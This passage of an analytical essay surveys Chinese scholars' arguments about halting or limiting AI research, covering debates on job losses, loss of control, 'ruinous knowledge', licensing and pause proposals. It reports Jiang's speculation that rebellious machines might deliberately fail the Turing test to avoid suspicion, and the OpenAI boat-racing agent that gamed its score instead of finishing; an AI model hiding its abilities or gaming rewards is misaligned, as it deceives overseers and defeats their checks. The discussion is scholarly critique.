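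Other Chinese scientists expected much less disruption. Zhu quotes Wang Feiyue (王飞跃) and Yi Jianqiang (易建强), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, who said in the same week that work would change form, not disappear, because someone would still have to supervise the AI. The solar-panel factory only partly fits this prediction, since its workers now have to write programs and read equipment data, but it employs far fewer of them. Wei Hui called such job losses the growing pains of an industry and pointed out that many factories in Zhejiang could not find enough workers.

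Liu Haijun (刘海军) (2021) gives a Marxist reply in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("AI's Role in Civilisation and the Paradoxes of Its Development"), arguing that AI reduces the labour a society needs, and that under private ownership the owners keep the gain while workers sink into a useless class. Under public ownership, Liu Haijun argues, everyone could enjoy the gain as free time. If that is right, stopping the technology would address the wrong cause. But Jiang also warned that people might lose their sense of worth, which a secure income does not prevent. Liu Haijun welcomes the free time that Jiang fears, so they disagree more about how it would affect people than about the technology itself.

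Jiang's practical advice was modest. He said that China was already a leader in the use of industrial robots and that local governments should not encourage factories to install them merely to cut costs. He made an exception for robots that improved how a product was made.

Jiang already feared losing control in 2015. In *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"), Liu Liyuan (刘力源) (2015) quotes him as calling AI and biological engineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He said that no theorem rules out a creation surpassing its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents.

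Jiang played a board game against a computer program that improved by studying strong players' games on the internet. Eventually he was winning fewer than one game in five. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that no online database contained, and he began winning 70 per cent of the time. A programmer could have fixed this by adding a rule that the program should learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang wondered whether a program could ever produce such a rule by itself. He said he would find that frightening, though he knew of no case.

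This is close to the distinction Zhao later drew between following rules and replacing them. But Zhao thinks somebody would have to build in the ability to replace rules, whereas Jiang sees no unbridgeable gap between intelligence and emotion and suspects that a complex enough machine might begin to feel on its own. He also thinks people might not recognise the change until it was too late. He imagined rebellious machines avoiding suspicion by agreeing never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He repeated the idea in 2017.

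No test result could reassure Jiang, because a machine that passes the test is a worry and one that fails may be pretending. Nobody can therefore disprove his suspicion, which is a weakness in the argument, but it explains why he wants to act at the source, since waiting for test results isn't safe if people cannot trust them.

Jiang draws many of his examples from fiction. He and Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋) had just translated a selection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*, including about ten stories about AI, most of which ended badly. He believes that Western science fiction now serves to question research. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), in *阐释的偏差* ("Errors of Interpretation"), objects that films show AI with human bodies and abilities that real systems lack, which gives the public needless hope or panic. Xu is right that a film is not evidence of what will happen, but some of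 the ideas Jiang borrows from fiction do not depend on the plot. He took Isaac Asimov's idea that a robot's body limits its computing power, and in 2015 he reasonably added that a machine connected to the internet escapes this limit because it can use thousands of other computers.

### The tiger cub

More than 300 people attended the Shanghai debate. Yu Hai (于海), a sociologist at Fudan University, chaired it, and the other speakers were Jiang, Wei Hui and Lin Longnian (林龙年), who studies the brain at East China Normal University. Wei had opened with a lecture on how little AI could do. Computers solved equations with ease, he said, but would break down over a children's puzzle put in words, such as how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with ten heads and thirty legs. (There are five of each, and any chatbot can now work it out.)

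One of Wei's slides mentioned driverless car accidents for which a court could find nobody guilty. Jiang asked what Wei could do about such harms, since he had foreseen them. Wei replied that researchers still understood the harms poorly and would therefore keep developing the technology. Jiang asked whether that was not a problem, and Wei agreed that it was.

Wei then gave an example that counted against his own position. A driverless car has to detect whether a traffic light is red, but other red and green things on the street confuse its camera. An engineer might put every set of lights on the internet, so that the car could use its satellite position to find the right junction and read the signal from a website. This works perfectly in theory, but anyone who broke into the website could change the signals and cause crashes. Wei said the engineer would try it anyway, because nobody had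 tried it before.

Jiang replied to Wei with a Chinese saying about people who rear a tiger and live to regret it (养虎为患). He said some people always trust to luck and tell themselves that the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He asked whether it would not be more reasonable to consider the danger before deciding whether to rear the tiger. Wei answered that while risks were small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was difficult and whether it could be done.

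With this comparison, Jiang assumes part of what he has to prove. People know what a tiger cub grows into because they know about grown tigers, but nobody had seen a fully developed AI. Wei could have replied that AI might turn out to be harmless, and that the only way to find out was to keep developing it. He in effect said this when he remarked that researchers did not yet know enough to judge the harms.

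The English scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, it has become too expensive to change. When Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2023) asked Liang Zheng (梁正), of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, about the problem, he thought that people had escaped it many times. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still adding safety devices such as airbags a century later. But Liang admitted that AI was moving much faster.

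The history of the car supports Wei's argument as long as people can repair the fault after each failure. If criminals attack the traffic-light website, people may die at a few junctions, and engineers will then shut the site down or secure it. Careful trial and error works well for failures like this, but it would not help with the kind Jiang has in mind, after which nobody could shut anything down or build a second version. Wei said that researchers could continue while they had control, but he did not explain how they could tell when they were about to lose it.

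Lin argued instead that science would always be a double-edged sword, but that the people who used it caused the harm, not the scientists. He added that fearing science would neither help a nation survive nor make society stand still. Liu Huajie, Jiang's ally in the earlier dispute over scientism, had already challenged the claim that only users are to blame in a 2010 reply to his colleague Zhang Kaixun (张开逊). Zhang had used that claim to reject the image of science as a double-edged sword, arguing that it blames the sword for what the swordsman does. Zhang was more consistent than Lin, who accepted the image but still blamed only the user. Yuan Wei (袁伟) later gave the claim a Marxist form in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, tracing all of AI's benefits and risks to its application, and that application to a society's mode of production.

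Blaming the user makes sense when somebody commits fraud with a program or sends a drone to kill, but it does not fit either of Jiang's two main fears. A factory owner who replaces most of the workers with robot arms is using the arms as their makers intended, so a rule against misuse would not cover it. A machine that nobody can correct no longer has a user to blame, and scientists would then be the last people who could have prevented the harm.

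Lin also told the audience that environmental changes had caused past extinctions and that no species had caused its own, so humans were unlikely to do so. But no earlier species could build a hydrogen bomb, so the record is of little use for predicting whether humans will destroy themselves.

### Wei Hui's line at consciousness

After Yu Hai mentioned that ethics already limited cloning, Wei asked whether AI should have similar legislation. He described research on brain-like computing as progressing from simulating how people calculate to how they reason and then how they remember. Once researchers come to simulating human consciousness, he said, it may be time to brake. He concluded that AI research should have a bottom line and must not touch "human consciousness" (人的意识).

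He based his argument on two films. In *I, Robot*, a company wants to destroy the one robot that has developed self-awareness and can dream, while the heroes fight to save it. In *A.I.*, as Wei retold it, a couple who have lost their son replace him with a robot boy. The boy never ages, outlives them, and misses them so badly that he sinks himself in the sea.

These are odd examples to use for a law meant to protect people, because in both films the conscious machine is the victim. The danger in *I, Robot* comes from another machine, a central computer that concludes from the laws meant to keep people safe that it should rule them. If the stories support a ban, they do so because it is cruel to make a machine that can suffer. That is a concern about felt experience, which Zhao's cap does not cover. Wei's phrase covers both felt experience and the ability to revise one's aims, and he did not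 say which he wanted the law to forbid.

The law on human cloning seems to work, which makes it an attractive model for AI. Chinese ministries prohibited research on cloning human beings in 2003, and implanting a cloned human embryo in a womb has been a crime in China since 2021. A doctor knows whether she has implanted an embryo, and a court can establish when. But a researcher trying to stop short of machine consciousness could not know when to stop, because nobody can tell where consciousness begins. Wei himself told the audience that consciousness was one of the great unsolved questions of science, that it seemed to emerge from the whole brain, and that the usual method of taking things apart might never explain it.

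Cloning law also allows research that stops just short of what it bans. Six months after the debate, a laboratory in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two monkeys by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Wei would presumably see this freedom as an advantage, since a limit set at consciousness leaves the rest of AI unrestricted. On Jiang's view, such a limit would let the technology develop until its danger became apparent.

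Engineers also took a different path from the one Wei described. He thought deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo and later ChatGPT, had little to do with how a brain works, because its networks used one type of unit where the brain has two, stacked a hundred layers where the cortex has six, and lacked the brain's feedback from higher regions to lower ones. He said it would fail within a few years as a path to brain-like AI. A law written around brain simulation would therefore have missed the systems that later made consciousness a practical question. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("Seventy Minutes with Huang Tiejun"), Huang (黄铁军), who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that AI does not yet have human-like consciousness but already reacts in ways that look conscious.

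Lin had no interest in slowing development. He said conscious robots would be a very important direction for brain-like AI, and that countries were certain to put large resources into them.

### Lin Longnian's objection

Lin had already used the point about other countries against Jiang. Yu Hai had quoted a line from the ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes*, "the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life", and said that an AI which ended the human race would violate the highest principle. (Zhao takes his principle of shengsheng from the same tradition.) Lin answered that extinction was not certain, and put the chances of people wiping out the machines and of the machines wiping out people at 50 per cent each.

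In that case, Jiang asked, why create them? He said that technology was a double-edged sword whose harmful edge was growing relative to the other, and that people had to stop some technologies at the source. Lin replied that if China did not develop AI, scientists in America and Britain would continue and speed up, and that a country that halted its science could only fall behind and be beaten (落后挨打), as China had been a century before, or be wiped out.

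Chinese schoolchildren learn that phrase as the lesson of the foreign invasions that began with the Opium War, and an appeal for China to stop alone is unlikely to overcome it. The State Council's national AI plan, dated the same day as the debate, also treated AI as a contest between countries. But Lin's two statements are hard to reconcile. If humanity really had an even chance of extinction, winning the race would bring China very little, because extinction would kill its people too.

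Suppose each project in the two-country example used above for Zhao's argument adds a chance *p* of disaster. With the same gains and losses as before, if its rival holds back, a country gets 12 − 100*p* by building and 0 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets −200*p* by building too and −8 − 100*p* by staying out. Once *p* is more than 12 per cent, holding back is better whether or not the rival builds. Lin's objection therefore works only if the danger is well below the fifty-fifty chance he had just named. He may have meant that figure lightly, or only for a war that had already begun, in which case he still needed to give Jiang an estimate of how likely such a war was.

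### "Contested, but now unavoidable"

Jiang did not press this, and agreed with Lin that if China did not develop AI, others would. He then turned to Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Jiang counts him among the promoters of the American project. Late in life, Einstein signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons. In Jiang's reading, Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had promoted it only because he had to.

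Jiang said that his new book, *今天让科学做什么* ("What Should We Let Science Do Today?"), divided science and technology into four types. He named two of them, work that is contested and unnecessary, and work that is contested but now unavoidable. The other two presumably cover uncontested work, split the same way. He put AI in the "contested but now unavoidable" class and gave the example of military AI, on which he thought the Americans were keenest. He said that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit in which it had built "two bombs and one satellite" (两弹一星), the usual name for the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

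He did not say what that spirit was, but an official statement records it. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government said that American threats had forced it to build the bomb. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed that all countries meet to agree to ban and destroy all of them. A government that treated AI this way would develop it reluctantly and keep asking all countries to stop together.

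Asking China alone to stop AI at the source would contradict Jiang's own classification, so his call amounts to a wish that all countries would halt together. He conveyed even this wish through the story of Einstein rather than as a proposal, and he did not name a treaty or inspectors. The only step he advised China to take by itself was to stop encouraging cost-cutting robots.

Jiang could say that his slogan applies to conscious machines, which are contested and unnecessary, while military AI is contested and unavoidable. That would bring him close to Wei's line and to Zhao's ban. But if Lin is right that other countries will pay for conscious robots, the reasoning Jiang accepted for military AI would require China to build them too. Because his classification depends partly on what rivals are doing, any dangerous technology moves from "unnecessary" to "unavoidable" as soon as one serious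 rival takes it up. His slogan would then exempt the technologies that most need stopping at the source.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt the word "unavoidable". The Americans built theirs because they feared a German one, but by late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued even though the original reason for it was gone. Anyone who believes a rival is forcing them to develop a technology should therefore keep checking whether the rival is really developing it, and be ready to stop if not. Jiang did not add this condition, though he could have done so without weakening his concession.

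It is also unclear whether the bomb is a good guide to AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin (苏若林) and Jia Kai (贾开) (2025), who teach at Jiang's university, identify two mistakes in such comparisons. People notice that both technologies are disruptive but overlook the differences in how they work and cause harm. They also treat the United States and China as new Cold War powers and forget everyone else. Both mistakes make a joint halt look easier than it is. In the 1940s, only a state could build a bomb, and bombs were not sold commercially. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the same model may plan deliveries for both a factory and an army. A halt would have to bind many more parties than the nuclear treaties did, and those parties would lose many more useful applications.

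Governments have come no closer to one since. An essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, CISS (2025), describes scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. According to the essay, experts repeatedly identify shared risks and sign declarations at conferences, but competition resumes when the panels end.

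Jiang made all these remarks before ChatGPT was released, so they don't show whether he has since changed his mind. His fears have gained more support than his remedy. Hinton once thought the risks of AI were remote, but in May 2023, just after leaving Google, he called them serious and fairly close, which was roughly Jiang's view in 2015. In the same talk, Wenhui Bao reported, Hinton called the idea of stopping AI naive.

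## Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu on knowledge that should not be produced

Jiang wanted to stop some technologies at the source because he doubted that anyone would notice the danger later. The historian Liu Yidong argues more generally that nobody can take knowledge back. A government can dismantle its bombs, but another government can still use the physics to build its own. Liu concludes that people have to control what researchers find out as well as what others do with it. His colleague Wang Yanyu applied the idea to AI.

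### Ruinous knowledge

Liu introduced the term "ruinous knowledge" in 1999. In his 2020 paper he defines it as the core principles and techniques behind weapons, or any other products, that could cause a devastating disaster. His examples are nuclear fission, the chain reaction, gene editing and recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another). Knowledge can be ruinous regardless of its discoverer's intentions or its good uses. Recombinant DNA counts even though drug companies use it to make insulin.

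His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Once people have produced a piece of scientific knowledge, nobody can get rid of it.
2. People tend to apply what they know, and rivalry makes states especially keen to apply the most destructive knowledge.
3. Research does not stop by itself, because curiosity, competition and money always drive it on.
4. The benefits of a frontier technology do not cancel out its worst harm.
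5. The means of destruction therefore keep growing, while the safeguards against them sometimes fail.
6. So people must choose which knowledge to produce, and some research must be off limits.

Many scientists accept that some technologies should be off limits but insist that science has no forbidden zones. Liu thinks this position is untenable because, if discoveries lead to applications more or less automatically, anyone who wants to prevent an application has to prevent the discovery.

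The history of the bomb supports that step less than he supposes. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for some eighty years, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Treaties, alliances and the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium held the others back. Liu replies that biological weapons and AI need no such rare materials. In *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by Technology, Undone by Technology", 2015), he pointed out that anyone could already download the gene sequence of smallpox, and that a good enough DNA synthesiser might one day turn the file into a virus. He expected ruinous knowledge to spread from states to terrorist groups and then to individuals.

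Something similar may be happening with cyberattacks. In April 2026, AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao (姚期智) met in London and warned that within a year, people with limited skills could have some of the cyberattack methods that states have, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Tsinghua University report on the meeting.

The fourth step is sound if the worst harm is the end of humanity, since no number of cured patients would make up for that. It is much less convincing for a disaster that kills a million people, because vaccines have saved far more than a million.

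In the 2015 essay Liu also explained why companies cannot slow down. A computer chip lasts seven or eight years, so a chip maker that waited for its customers' old chips to wear out would go bankrupt. It has to keep selling better ones, which requires new science. He compared the United States to a village paper mill that gets rich by leaving its waste for the neighbours. He blamed the Western market economy for this, but Chinese companies, such as phone makers in Shenzhen, have the same reason to release new models every year.

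The nearest Western idea is the "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This category is broader than Liu's, and it emphasizes spreading information rather than discovering it. A scientist could avoid spreading dangerous information by keeping quiet, but Liu doesn't believe it would stay secret, so he wants to prevent the discovery.

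### How a small yearly risk adds up

Liu says the danger accumulates until a disaster is certain. His 2020 paper contains no calculation, but a simple one illustrates the claim. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting past all the safeguards and causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.99 for one year and 0.99ⁿ for *n* years. With *k* such technologies, each failing independently, it is 0.99ᵏⁿ. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe.

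| Years | One technology | Five technologies | One at first, then one more each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 78% |

Liu dismisses as a platitude the usual view that global catastrophes would be terrible but are unlikely. The table partly supports him, because it shows that a risk nobody would worry about in a given year becomes serious within a lifetime. The last column is closest to his picture of accumulating knowledge.

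The 1 per cent is invented, however, and the forecasts Liu quotes in 2015 differ widely. He reports that Bill Joy, an American computer scientist, put the chance of an event that overturns civilisation at 50 per cent within twenty years, or about 3.4 per cent a year. Bostrom estimated at least a 20 per cent chance of human extinction this century, or a little over 0.2 per cent a year. The two forecasts are not of quite the same thing, but Joy's yearly rate is about fifteen times Bostrom's minimum. If Joy's rate lasted a century, the chance of avoiding such an event would be only about 3 per cent.

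Experience does not narrow this down much. Liu quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty as saying that humanity survived the first fifty years after the bomb by pure accident. There has been no nuclear war for 81 years. If the yearly chance had been 5 per cent, the probability of this would have been less than 2 per cent, so the true figure was probably lower. But if the yearly chance had been 1 per cent, the probability would have been 44 per cent. The record is compatible with both Rorty's view and the view that deterrence works well.

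The technologies might also cause disasters together, for example if a single great war brought both nuclear and biological attacks. The table would then overstate the chance of at least one disaster. However, AI could raise that chance by helping people make viruses.

The most important assumption is that the yearly risk stays the same. If better safeguards halved it every decade, the total risk from a single technology that began at 1 per cent a year would never exceed about 18 per cent. Disaster is certain in the long run only if safeguards don't improve fast enough, so Liu has to show that they won't.

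The calculation also shows that Liu's remedy is incomplete. If people stopped producing ruinous knowledge after the first dangerous technology, the risk over fifty years would fall from 78 to 39 per cent. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk would keep growing because, by Liu's account, nobody can get rid of the first technology. Limiting research can therefore only supplement, not replace, the safeguards he considers hopeless.

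Xu Xu (徐旭), Qiao Yan (乔雁) and Chen Fan (陈凡) (2025), in *科技重大风险研究的范式问题与价值探究*, object to such arithmetic altogether, complaining that earlier attempts to express major technological risks as probabilities or expected losses neglected the ethical question. Someone who knew the figure was 39 per cent would still have to decide whether anybody had the right to take that risk on behalf of everybody else.

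### Why Liu expects the safeguards to fail

Liu lists ten gaps in the safeguards, some of which overlap. The simplest is that ethics codes and laws would have to restrain every laboratory in the world. Ordinary laws can work even if a few people break them, because one thief does limited damage. But a discovery has to be made only once, and Liu counts 233 countries and territories where it could happen. The United States did not allow a technique that produces a baby with DNA from three people, so an American team went to Mexico, where no rule prevented it, and the baby was born in 2016.

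This example illustrates evasion well, but it is a poor example of danger because the technique lets a mother avoid passing on a grave disease, and Britain had legalised it the year before. Countries took different positions on the technique because reasonable people disagree about it.

Liu also does not expect scientists to solve the problem by being more conscientious. Otto Hahn, who discovered fission, was doing responsible research by any ordinary standard and received a Nobel Prize for it. The Americans who built the atomic bomb thought they were acting responsibly too, because Germany might have built one first.

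Liu also argues that people at the front of a field can create dangers, deliberately or not, that less able inspectors cannot recognise. Liu compares this to drug testing in sport, where a chemist who invents a new drug knows more about it than the people who have to test for it.

He also cites a rise in reported leaks at American biological laboratories, from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. The number of laboratories grew much more slowly. But reports increase when laboratories disclose leaks more honestly as well as when they become more careless, so these figures cannot show whether safety got worse.

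His best point may be about correcting mistakes. He compares society to a high-speed train whose passengers discover they are going the wrong way but keep travelling while they argue about it. To correct a large mistake, he says, people must agree that it is one, expect to gain from correcting it, and be able to act together. They had at least reached agreement on the environment, but not on dangerous technology.

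### Licences, lifetime bans and a world law

Liu first asks for a slowdown or pause in high-risk frontier research. He argues that people lose some time if the pessimists are wrong but may lose everything if the optimists are wrong. He says a few decades make little difference given humanity's long future, but he doesn't account for the patients who would die in that time waiting for a treatment.

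He then proposes "hard ethics" (硬伦理). Anyone working in a high-risk field, such as synthetic biology, gene editing or strong AI, would need a licence from a national or international authority. Researchers who broke the rules would lose their licences and be permanently barred from working in the field or publishing results. Every published text, picture or video of high-risk results would carry a code that traced it to a licensed author, and an automatic system would delete anything without a valid code. All countries would apply the same law, agreed through the United Nations and similar bodies. Before developing a technology, people would have to show that its harms were controllable, however great its benefits.

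These measures would be more likely to stop a careless professor than a malicious one, who has no wish to publish anyway. Liu's own objection about drug testing would also apply to the licensing authority, because its officials would have to understand the work as well as the people doing it do. He has just argued that existing laws fail because countries differ and compete, and a world law made by treaty through the United Nations would have to overcome the same differences.

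A 2024 paper, *从中国式现代化看科技重大风险全球治理* ("Global Governance of Major Technological Risks from the Perspective of Chinese Modernisation"), says that nobody can contain such risks while great powers treat one another as enemies. It looks to China to lead the world out of this rivalry. Liu ends his 2020 paper in similar terms. More practically, he also suggests paying people very well for making the world safer, so that safety gains an interest group as strong as those behind new products.

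By 2024 he was putting more weight on changing science itself. In *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* he calls transforming science the fundamental cure, and recommends planning for the worst case (底线思维) so that governments can act before everyone agrees. In the Chinese abstract he also mentions speeding up the creation of a world centre of science, which is surprising because he wants parts of science to slow down.

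### Wang Yanyu's application to AI

Wang begins with harm that AI had already done by 2020, which he attributes to faults in the technology, human misuse, and the combination of AI with other sciences. An American program that predicted reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded staff at a British subsidiary to send them money. AI had found nearly 6,000 previously unknown viruses, and Wang feared it could also help design new ones.

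One of his examples of lost control is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another is an automatic system on a Boeing 737 MAX, which acted on false sensor readings and kept forcing the nose down against the pilots' efforts until the plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The Boeing system was an ordinary control program that learned nothing, so it is doubtful that it was AI. But it is a strong counterexample to Zhao's belief that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.

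Wang distinguishes two kinds of strong AI. "Strong AI1" would become conscious and set out to control people. He considers this unachievable and more a matter for philosophy than for science. "Strong AI2" would be able to change its goals or form new ones, and act on them, whether or not it was conscious. Wang thinks this kind will very probably appear if research continues long enough, because AI researchers are always trying to make their systems more autonomous.

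He suggests seven ways in which it could arise:

- Armies or companies might give partly autonomous machines full autonomy.
- Machines might learn from one another.
- Devices might go on learning from their users without passing through the maker's servers.
- A program might improve its own code.
- A machine's behaviour might change when it met an unfamiliar situation.
- A "seed AI" might develop goals that nobody gave it.
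- Engineers might build AI from living brain tissue or copied memories.

The examples are weaker than the list because neither involves a machine choosing a new goal. Google's AutoML designed new AI systems in 2017, but for tasks that engineers had set. The Russian robot Promobot left its laboratory twice in one week in 2016, which many people took for a publicity stunt. Still, Wang's category avoids a difficulty in Zhao's. Zhao fears a machine that thinks about its aims and rejects them, while Wang's category would include a machine whose aims drifted without any thought. A ban on the first kind of machine would miss the second, although both might disobey.

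### Why Wang thinks governance fails

Wang counted more than seventy sets of ethical rules for AI and thought most lacked clear limits and penalties. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers signed a declaration against autonomous weapons that kill. Two months later, at the United Nations in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on them. In a report the following year, government experts asked only that the weapons comply with the existing laws of war.

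He is no more hopeful about self-regulation. Google gave up an American military project called Maven after its employees protested, but Amazon and Microsoft continued to seek military work. If one company refuses a contract on moral grounds and a competitor takes it, the weapon still gets built.

Terrorists add to the problem because they can copy a program far more easily than a bomb. Another difficulty is that researchers believe no area of innovation should be off limits. Joseph Redmon, who invented a widely used method of recognising objects in images, gave up the field because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. A former Google researcher replied that scientists should warn people about such effects rather than stop working. Wang expects nearly all scientists to agree with the former Google researcher.

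He therefore wants red lines for research. The authorities would warn about lines of research likely to cause serious social harm, punish people who pursued them and stop the work. He proposes fines, loss of funding and criminal prosecution. Only states, funding bodies and courts can impose these penalties, but he does not name a particular authority. Learned societies and the press would help draw up rules, and employees would pressure their managers. He would accept an agreement between only two or three companies, as long as they followed it.

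He does not say where the lines should go. His argument points to strong AI2, yet he asks only for special attention to it and does not explicitly forbid it. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (翁春露) (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, shows that the same worst-case thinking can lead to milder proposals. Weng imagines an AI "Chernobyl" and asks for safety thresholds, back-up systems and plans for the worst case, but engineers could meet all of these requirements and continue their research.

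### Telling in advance what is ruinous

Wang admits that people often cannot judge whether a new AI technique will do harm, or how. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a good example. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, so a board looking for ruinous knowledge that year would have seen a better way to translate English into German. Five years later, the transformer was the basis of ChatGPT.

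Liu's theory of why this happens goes a step beyond Collingridge's dilemma. People can reach new knowledge only from knowledge close to it. Nobody can recognise a dangerous discovery while it is still far off, and by the time neighbouring discoveries have made it recognisable, too many people are about to make it. People would agree only to a forbidden zone that is too narrow to work.

Fission fits this description almost perfectly. In 1938, Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements similar to radium, when they found barium, a sign that the atom had split. To prevent the discovery, a government would have had to forbid a large part of nuclear physics years earlier, without being able to say why. Within a year of the news, physicists published about a hundred papers on fission.

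Liu's licences cover whole fields so that no one has to foresee particular discoveries. Licensing keeps out reckless people, but Hahn, whose work is Liu's best example of ruinous knowledge, was careful, and any sensible board would have given him a licence.

A published list of forbidden topics might even make matters worse, because ill-intentioned people would learn from it where to look. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

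Foresight is still possible. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew which element could sustain it, and had his patent kept secret. Foresight about AI is in one respect easier than it was for Hahn's contemporaries, because laboratories openly say they want to build systems that improve themselves, and limiting a declared aim requires less foresight than limiting whatever might turn out to be dangerous.

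### Fission, gene splicing and cloning as precedents

Yao Licheng (姚立澄) (2023), in *"核风险"亟待防控的重大科技风险*, treats the discovery of fission as the start of the age of technological risk. In 1939 Szilard made an early attempt at restraint by asking physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions. A group in Paris refused, but from 1940 American physicists withheld important measurements, including some on graphite, which probably helped keep the German project on a slower path. They gained time through secrecy while continuing their research, so the episode supports limits on publication but not on discovery.

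Biologists went further in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, they did. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which governments later relaxed because the early fears had proved exaggerated. This moratorium is the best precedent for a pause, and it worked partly because the scientists were few, knew one another and mostly depended on public money. The precedent is awkward for Liu, who still counts recombinant DNA as ruinous.

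Liu prefers to compare Asilomar with the 2015 summit in Washington on human gene editing. He cites a study by Gao Lu (高璐) which found that biology had advanced enormously in the forty years between the two meetings, while society's ability to cope had hardly improved. This gap became clear in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui (贺建奎) announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in violation of Chinese rules. The rules did not prevent the births, but his three-year prison sentence gave other scientists a reason to hesitate.

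Governments have also stopped research by refusing to pay for it. From 2014 to 2017, the United States suspended funding for experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Liu complains that the United States approved such experiments on bird flu again in late 2018. Wang's proposal to withdraw funding would have a similar effect on a university, but much less on a company that pays for its own AI.

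The Biological Weapons Convention permits research for defence, and Liu argues that this exception lets states study the germs they have promised not to use. A similar exception for AI safety would be hard to avoid, because guarding against a dangerous system requires knowing how it works.

The ban on human cloning, Wei Hui's model for a law on AI, is the ban that has held best, but it forbids cloning people, not learning how to do it. An American team made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and knowledge of how to clone has kept growing. States also never had much reason to race to clone people, because a cloned baby gives them no advantage in war or trade.

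These cases support restricting particular experiments and uses, and pausing briefly while people work out safety rules. They give little support to the idea that anyone can prevent a whole body of knowledge from being produced. The historical record is somewhat biased against Liu's view, though, because historians can't write about discoveries that were successfully prevented, or about a dangerous idea that a physicist abandoned without telling anyone.

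Zeng Yi doubts that precedents can settle the matter for the most advanced AI. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), a conversation with the newspaper commentator Peng Fei (彭飞), he says that superintelligence cannot simply be compared with any earlier tool because it might have a mind of its own. If he is right, the usual sequence of discovery, accident and regulation is a poor guide. Liu's account of risk accumulating slowly may not apply either, because a single system that people could not correct would be dangerous enough on its own.

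## Proposals to limit or slow AI without banning a kind of it

Liu Yidong would require licences for whole fields of research, and Zhao would permanently ban self-aware machines. Other Chinese scholars propose milder limits, asking developers to wait for safety work to catch up, pursue less ambitious goals, or drop particular projects that would do people little good.

### Zeng Yi and the six-month pause

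In March 2023 Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer. They wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling their existing products.

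The pause would have stopped a few training projects, probably none of them Chinese. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released its chatbot Ernie the same month, and it was weaker than GPT-4. A Chinese company could have complied fully with the letter and spent the six months catching up.

Zeng told Shen that AI was as important a threat as climate change and perhaps a more urgent one. He said each advance in the technology requires a matching advance in ethics and safety. When Shen asked whether people could keep AI a tool forever, he answered that they had no choice but to try, using laws, testing and careful deployment. He also wanted cities to leave room for people who preferred to live without AI. He treated the six months as only a suggestion, and doubted that people could understand the risks and guard against them in that time.

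The main weakness of the proposal, as his doubt suggests, is that the pause would end on a set date whether or not anyone had solved anything. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months on all its chips, and its stock of chips doubles in that time. Its next three models would use 1, 2 and 4 units of computing power. If a pause made it skip the second, it could keep buying chips and train the third on schedule. The public would have six more months with the weaker model, but the next one would be a fourfold jump in computing power, and safety researchers would never have studied the model in between. The company's engineers would also have learned less, so the third model might be late or somewhat worse. The signatories did endorse an earlier suggestion by OpenAI that leading developers should at some point limit the growth of computing power. That would have prevented the jump,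 but it was not part of the pause they asked for.

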